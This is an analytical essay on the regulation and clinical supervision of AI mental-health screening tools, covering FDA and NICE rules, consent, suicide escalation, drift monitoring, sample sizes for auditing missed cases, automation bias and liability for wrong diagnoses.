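Many developers complain that the rules keep useful tools from patients. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Innolitics argues that regulators should also count the harm to patients whose illness goes undetected while a tool awaits review.

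This argument is persuasive where the alternative is no assessment. But Innolitics' own examples show that FDA review is only part of the problem. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised digital treatments and still went bankrupt in 2023, with revenue of $12.7 million and expenses of $136 million. Insurers want evidence that a product works in ordinary care and saves money, and FDA authorisation does not provide that evidence.

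Innolitics also makes the opposite complaint, that makers can too easily avoid review by using the decision support exemption, marketing the product as a wellness tool, or adding a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's committee that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis.

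Both complaints can be right, because the American rules depend heavily on the type of data and the intended user. A voice screen that only prompts a doctor to ask about depression needs FDA review, while a written list that leaves out bipolar disorder may not need it, although the list could do more harm if the doctor relies on it to prescribe an antidepressant.

The exemption also assumes that professionals who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In experiments, clinicians often accepted wrong recommendations, even ones that came with explanations. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not require every developer to do so.

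Innolitics proposes requiring less evidence before sale and much more afterwards, arguing that monitoring can detect errors that a trial misses. This argument is less convincing in psychiatry, where monitoring would find most wrong diagnoses only if the maker paid clinicians to reassess some patients. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen also warned the committee that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself when harmed patients seek compensation.

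It would be fairer to require less of tools that only prompt an interview and more of tools that name a diagnosis, whatever data they use. Makers of exempt software that lists possible diagnoses could publish its error rates and run a small study with deliberately wrong suggestions to see how many clinicians accept them. Such a study would cost far less than the $16 million that Kintsugi reportedly spent. A voice screening tool could enter supervised use earlier if its maker had already set aside money to interview a sample of the patients it did not flag.

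## How a clinic should introduce, supervise and monitor a tool

If regulators allow a company to sell a tool, the clinic still has to decide which patients use it, who reads the results and what staff do when it fails.

Suppose a mental health service that works with several primary care practices wants to use a tool that questions patients by text before their first appointment. The tool summarises the answers for the clinician and flags probable depression. The service sees 250 new patients a month, 8% of whom have major depression. The tool has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, as in the earlier primary care example.

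### What published guidance covers

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues advise primary care doctors. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a summary from the journal's publisher, sets out the advice in eight steps. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, by Mi-Ae Yang and Kang-Su Ha (August 2026), defines five levels of use for counselling software, from offline research to autonomous operation. In England, NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) covers Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, two chatbots that collect information from people seeking talking therapy.

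| | Nadkarni and colleagues | Yang and Ha | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A defined function, under supervision | Up to routine supervised use; never autonomous | Gathering information, not diagnosis |
| Responsible person | The clinician | A named clinical owner | A health professional assesses each patient |
| Emergencies | An explicit route to help | Immediate clinician review under the local protocol | A professional contacts the patient |
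| Monitoring | Accuracy, drift and fairness | Performance, workload and incidents | Makers collect evidence for three years |
| When to stop | Not among the eight steps | Repeated dangerous omissions, or failures above "local tolerance" | NICE can withdraw its recommendation |

All three keep a person in charge and require a way to reach someone in an emergency. They are least specific about numbers. Yang and Ha let each institution decide how many failures it will tolerate, and none of the eight steps from Nadkarni and colleagues specifies how many patients an audit needs.

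The guidance has also not been tested. Yang and Ha built their framework from a Korean dataset and its documentation. They did not try it with clinicians or patients, and they state that it does not establish safety. In *Governance-ready AI in mental health* (2026), Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues conclude that safeguards for generative AI need independent validation before anyone relies on them.

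NICE's approach comes closest to a test, because it permits the two chatbots only while their makers gather evidence. The external assessment, summarised in the database of INAHTA, a network of health technology assessment agencies, found no relevant information on quality and accuracy. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* makes the companies responsible for collecting and analysing the new data, so NICE will be judging evidence from firms that have an interest in the result.

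### Before the first patient

The service should write down which functions of the tool it will use, because approval of a product may cover only some of them. When NICE assessed Limbic Access, it left out diagnosis because the NHS manual for talking therapies reserves naming a patient's problem for a full assessment led by a clinician. Yet the tool can suggest a name for the problem, and its report to the clinician includes "diagnosis predictors". A service that recorded only "Limbic Access, recommended by NICE" could use a diagnostic function that NICE had not assessed.

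In the example, the clinic might limit the tool to adults with a new mood problem who read one of the languages in which the maker tested it. Clinicians could use a flag to prepare for the interview, but nobody would be allowed to use the absence of a flag as a reason to cancel it.

Some patients should not use the tool. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 article on generative AI in mental health interventions, recommends excluding or closely monitoring people with psychosis, active suicidality or severe dissociation. Identifying these patients is difficult when the software questions them before any clinician has met them. Somebody would have to read each referral first, and some referrals will not mention these problems.

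One named clinician should be responsible for the tool and have the power to switch it off. Balcombe and colleagues describe an Australian handbook whose 13 questions for services include who holds a clinical veto. A committee can approve a tool, but it cannot fill this role alone because a dangerous fault needs a decision the same day. At Central and North West London, an NHS trust, a group of senior leaders meets bi-monthly to oversee AI, according to NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026).

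The service should then run a silent trial. In three months, the service would see 750 patients, about 60 of them depressed. If clinicians interviewed all 750 and the tool had identified 48 of the 60, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 68% to 88%. A trial of this size is large enough to detect a severe problem with the tool, but not a moderate one.

Training should show staff how the tool can fail. In *Pragmatic AI-augmentation in mental healthcare*, Kellogg and Sadeh-Sharvit (2022) suggest letting clinicians experience failures during training, such as an important alert that never appears. Sadeh-Sharvit works for Eleos Health, which sells AI to mental health services, but this advice does little to promote its product. The clinic could give staff ten fictional reports, three of which omit a manic episode or include a false symptom, and see how many errors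 they catch.

### Consent and privacy

Guidance differs on whether patients must agree to the use of AI or only be told about it. Yang and Ha ask institutions to disclose AI whenever it influences the record, triage or what the patient reads. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry also asks for disclosure to patients and families. Nadkarni and colleagues want clinicians to discuss data storage, sharing and retraining as part of informed consent.

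The American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (2026) helps a clinic prepare for that conversation. It covers how long the company keeps data, where it stores them, whether it trains its model on them and whether users can delete or correct them. A clinic needs this information to explain to patients what they are agreeing to.

Consent also requires that patients who decline the tool can have an ordinary interview without losing their place in the queue. In a trial of AI note-taking at an NHS trust in northern England, between 89% and 96% of patients agreed, depending on the team. At those rates, 10 to 28 of the example service's 250 monthly patients would decline.

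A patient who is manic or psychotic may be unable to weigh whether to agree to the tool, and one who fears surveillance may be frightened by being recorded. Staff can interview these patients themselves and offer the tool later. In May 2026, Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists announced that it was preparing guidance on AI note-taking with NHS England. The guidance would address capacity, privacy and trust (RCPsych, 2026).

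### Who sees the result, and what they do with it

The tool's report should go to the clinician who will interview the patient. Receptionists should not act on it, and the patient should not receive a diagnosis by text. Yang and Ha want the record to store only the version a clinician has approved, along with the reviewer's name, the time and any follow-up.

They also propose an automatic check for missing risks, unsupported statements and overconfident diagnoses before the clinician reads the draft. They ran simple rules of this kind on 139 summaries by a Korean language model, and 127 (91%) triggered at least one rule. No clinician judged how many of these flags were correct. A check that flags nine in ten drafts does little to help the clinician decide which ones need the most attention.

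The summaries left out words about self-harm or suicide in eight of the 139 cases (6%). But the 139 include patients who never mentioned either, so the omission rate among those who did may be much higher.

Clinicians still have to correct the text, and they need time to do it. In the note-taking trial, 61% to 80% of participants reported that the output was correct without editing, but a sizeable minority did not. NICE expects services to spend any time saved on better conversations with patients, not on extra appointments. The NHS Providers guide, however, presents hours saved and added capacity as successes, and it gives no comparison group for the hours saved. The NHS Confederation's *New project to explore the role of AI in mental health services* discloses that Limbic was a partner in the project behind the guide.

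When a clinician disagrees with the tool, the service should record both conclusions and a short reason, such as "low mood began after a bereavement" or "patient misread question 4".

The clinic also needs a rule for patients who get "no result", which neither Yang and Ha's framework nor the eight steps provides. The simplest rule is to interview these patients as if the tool did not exist and count their wait from the date of referral. Staff should record "no result" as its own category so that nobody later reads it as a negative.

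### Suicidal thoughts and psychosis

A clinic whose tool asks patients about suicide at any hour has a duty to respond at any hour. Living Well Consortium, which provides talking therapy in Birmingham, introduced a chatbot for self-referral. According to NHS Providers, 40% of the consortium's referrals now arrive outside working hours, and its screening process flags 12% of incoming patients for risk. At the same rates, the example service would receive about 30 risk flags a month, 12 of them outside working hours.

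If nobody reads those 12 until Monday, the tool has recorded an emergency without helping. The service can pay for an on-call clinician, arrange a direct transfer to a crisis team, or make the tool available only when staff are present. Restricting hours is cheapest, but it removes one of the tool's main attractions for people who work during the day.

Before the first question, patients should learn who will read their answers, how soon, and what will happen if they describe a plan to kill themselves. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* tells practitioners to explain the limits of confidentiality early, because the duty to share information overrides confidentiality when there is an immediate risk to life.

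Staff should not assume a patient is safe because the tool has not flagged them. NHS England tells practitioners not to use scores or categories such as "low risk" to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact.

That figure shows that most deaths occur among people who would have been sent home on a rating of low or no risk, so a report that displays "suicide risk: low" is dangerous. The assessments could still have some value. If 95% of patients are rated low or no risk, the other 5% would die at almost five times the rate of that group. A service should ask what any "risk level" in a product's report means. NICE lists risk levels among the contents of the Limbic Access report.

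Rules that search for words like "suicide" can also miss indirect statements, such as a man's comment that his family would manage better without him. In an invented example from Yang and Ha, a person speaks of hopelessness and being a burden, but the software's summary mentions only anxiety and poor sleep. Their procedure would send that summary to a clinician, but the rules they ran on the 139 summaries relied on keywords. A clinician still has to ask every patient about suicide.

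Psychosis is harder to detect from typed answers, because a patient may hide a delusional belief or describe it as fact. The tool should include a button that calls a person. It should also alert a clinician to call the patient the same day if the patient gives incoherent answers, reports hearing voices that give commands, or suddenly abandons the interview.

There is little research on how well arrangements for responding to high-risk patients work. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of support chatbots for people with cancer, found that only eight of 24 reports described crisis escalation, referral or another response to high risk. A trial of Limbic Access excluded people in crisis, according to its registry entry on MedPath. The exclusion was sensible, but it means the trial cannot show whether patients in danger reach help.

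The service can test the route by having a staff member enter an invented emergency at 11 pm on a Saturday and time how long somebody takes to call.

### What the service can monitor without new diagnoses

Staff can detect some changes from the data the tool already produces. The service can track missing answers, abandoned interviews, languages used and patients' ages each week. If the share of blank answers about sleep rises from 2% to 20% after a redesign of the form, staff can fix the form without interviewing anyone.

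The distribution of scores is almost as easy to monitor. The example tool should flag about 62 of 250 patients a month, and if only chance caused the number to vary, it would fall between 49 and 75 in about 95% of months. If the tool flagged 90, the clinic would need to look beyond the count to find out why. The model may have changed, or more people may be depressed because a local factory closed.

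The service can separate these causes by running the same 100 stored cases through the tool every week. The cases don't change, so any shift in their scores must come from the software. The service should compare the result for each case as well as the total number flagged, because a new model can flag different people without changing the total.

Changes in the override rate can show that clinicians are responding differently to the tool. If they rejected 40% of its flags in the first month and 5% in the sixth, a second clinician should reassess some of the cases in which they accepted the flag. The service should separately count patients whom the tool cleared but a clinician diagnosed, because these cases show that clinicians are still looking for what the tool misses.

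To check calibration, a clinic needs diagnoses to compare with the tool's probabilities. Fazilati and colleagues recommend summary measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well). A perfect score is 0, but a low score can't be judged on its own. A tool that gave every patient in this service an 8% probability would be useless, yet it would score 0.074.

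### Why missed cases are expensive to count

To learn how many depressed patients the tool misses, somebody has to assess patients it cleared. The number of depressed patients needed to estimate sensitivity is:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

To estimate a sensitivity near 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the service needs n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246, patients with depression. Because 8% of patients are depressed, it must fully assess 246 / 0.08 = 3,075 people, which is a year of new patients. For equally precise results in a group that makes up a tenth of new patients, it would need about 30,750 people, which would take more than ten years.

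Whether interviewing only a sample of patients saves effort depends on how the sample is chosen. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, the tool flags 248 and clears 752. Of those it clears, 152 score just below the threshold, and these include 12 of the 16 cases the tool misses. The table shows what three sampling schemes need to reach the same 5-point margin, assuming the interviewers have not seen the tool's output.

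| Who gets a blind interview | Patients using the tool | Months | Blind interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,075 | 12 | 3,075 |
| Everyone flagged and a random quarter of those cleared | 10,500 | 42 | 4,600 |
| Half of those flagged, everyone just below the threshold and a quarter of the rest | 5,500 | 22 | 2,400 |

Sampling a quarter of all cleared patients requires more interviews than assessing everyone, because each missed case in the sample counts as four, which increases the effect of chance. Concentrating on patients who score just below the threshold saves about a fifth of the interviews but takes almost twice as long. It also works only if most missed cases score in that range, and a patient who denies every symptom may score near zero.

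A cheaper plan is to look for a large fall in sensitivity instead of measuring sensitivity exactly. Every three months, the service could interview 200 randomly chosen patients whom the tool had cleared. It would normally expect to find about four with depression, and could investigate if it found nine or more. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. But if sensitivity fell to 60%, the service would detect the fall in only about 45% of quarters, so the fault could easily go undetected for half a year.

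Ten similar services could together assess 3,075 patients in five weeks. They would all have to use the same version of the tool and the same interview. Each service's results would also have to be checked separately, because the combined results could hide poor results at one service. The tool's maker or a national body is better placed to organise this than a single clinic.

### When the tool influences its own test

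The diagnoses clinicians already record, which many services would prefer to use, may partly repeat the tool's output because those clinicians have seen it.

Of every 1,000 patients in the example, the tool correctly flags 64 and wrongly flags 184. Suppose clinicians confirm all 64 and also accept half of the false flags, the rate at which participants accepted wrong advice in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. They would then record depression in 156 flagged patients. Suppose also that they look less carefully at the 752 cleared patients and find four of the 16 who are depressed.

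| Measure | According to the clinic's records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 160 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 80% |

The records make the tool look very accurate because the clinicians followed its suggestions. If the maker retrained the model on them, the new version would learn the old version's mistakes as correct answers.

A tool is less likely to influence clinicians' diagnoses if they write them down before opening its report, provided they have not read its summary either. A stronger check is an extra interview by someone who knows neither the tool's output nor the recorded diagnosis. Patients can refuse this interview, and those who refuse may differ from those who accept, so the service should report how many refused.

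### Incidents, updates and switching off

Staff should report the tool's dangerous omissions even when a clinician caught them in time. In Britain, they can report safety problems with medical devices to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. A useful report includes the tool's version, the patient's original answers, and what the clinician saw and decided.

Incident reports will miss many wrong diagnoses, because nobody recognises them at the time. Twice a year, the service could search its records for patients whose diagnosis changed from depression to bipolar disorder and check whether the tool had asked them about mania.

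Yang and Ha require a fixed model version before clinicians use the tool, even in a pilot. A clinic that rents a language model needs a contract that fixes the version or at least requires notice of every change. After an update, the clinic should rerun its stored cases. If the tool conducts interviews, a second clinician should also check the first new cases against the full transcripts.

A rule for switching the tool off works best if the service writes it before staff get used to the tool. In the example, the responsible clinician could stop the tool the same day if an urgent disclosure failed to reach a person, if the supplier changed the model without notice, or if a report appeared in the wrong patient's record. The service could pause it while staff investigate if the number of flags fell outside the expected range two months in a row, or if a quarterly sample contained nine missed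 cases.

Switching the tool off does not help patients whom the faulty version has already assessed. If a fault lasted two months, the tool would have cleared about 376 people, and the service would need its version log to know whom to call back. The service also needs enough staff who can still take a history without the software.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Professional bodies place responsibility on the clinician. Under guidelines from the Australian Psychological Society, psychologists remain fully responsible for their services, including anything the technology generates. *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the association of North American psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), likewise states that AI cannot take on professional responsibility. Nadkarni and colleagues warn of "negligent delegation", in which a clinician lets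 software do a task that required the clinician's own judgement.

The objection is that clinicians then take the blame for things they do not control. They did not choose the training data, cannot stop an update and may have no say in how long their appointments last. The American Psychiatric Association's proposal to shift liability to developers would address this.

Dividing responsibility by who could have prevented the error is fairer. Suppose a doctor relies on the tool's report and prescribes an antidepressant alone to a woman with low mood and a past manic episode, and she becomes manic. If the report recorded that she had never been manic although the tool had not asked, the main fault is the developer's. If it read "Past mania: not asked" and the doctor had time to ask but did not, the fault is the doctor's. If the institution allowed ten minutes per patient, or kept using the tool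 after staff had reported the same omission, the institution is at fault.

Several of these can be true at once, and courts in different countries may divide the blame differently. If all liability moved to developers, they would be liable for things they cannot control, such as a clinic using the tool on excluded patients, and clinicians and managers would have less reason to check. Leaving it all with clinicians gives developers and managers too little reason to fix faults that only they can fix.

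Before introducing a tool, a clinic can require the developer by contract to keep logs, announce changes and pay for harm caused by defects in the software. It can also adopt a policy that sets the time for each review and lets clinicians refuse, without penalty, to approve a report when they lack that time or cannot see the patient's original answers.
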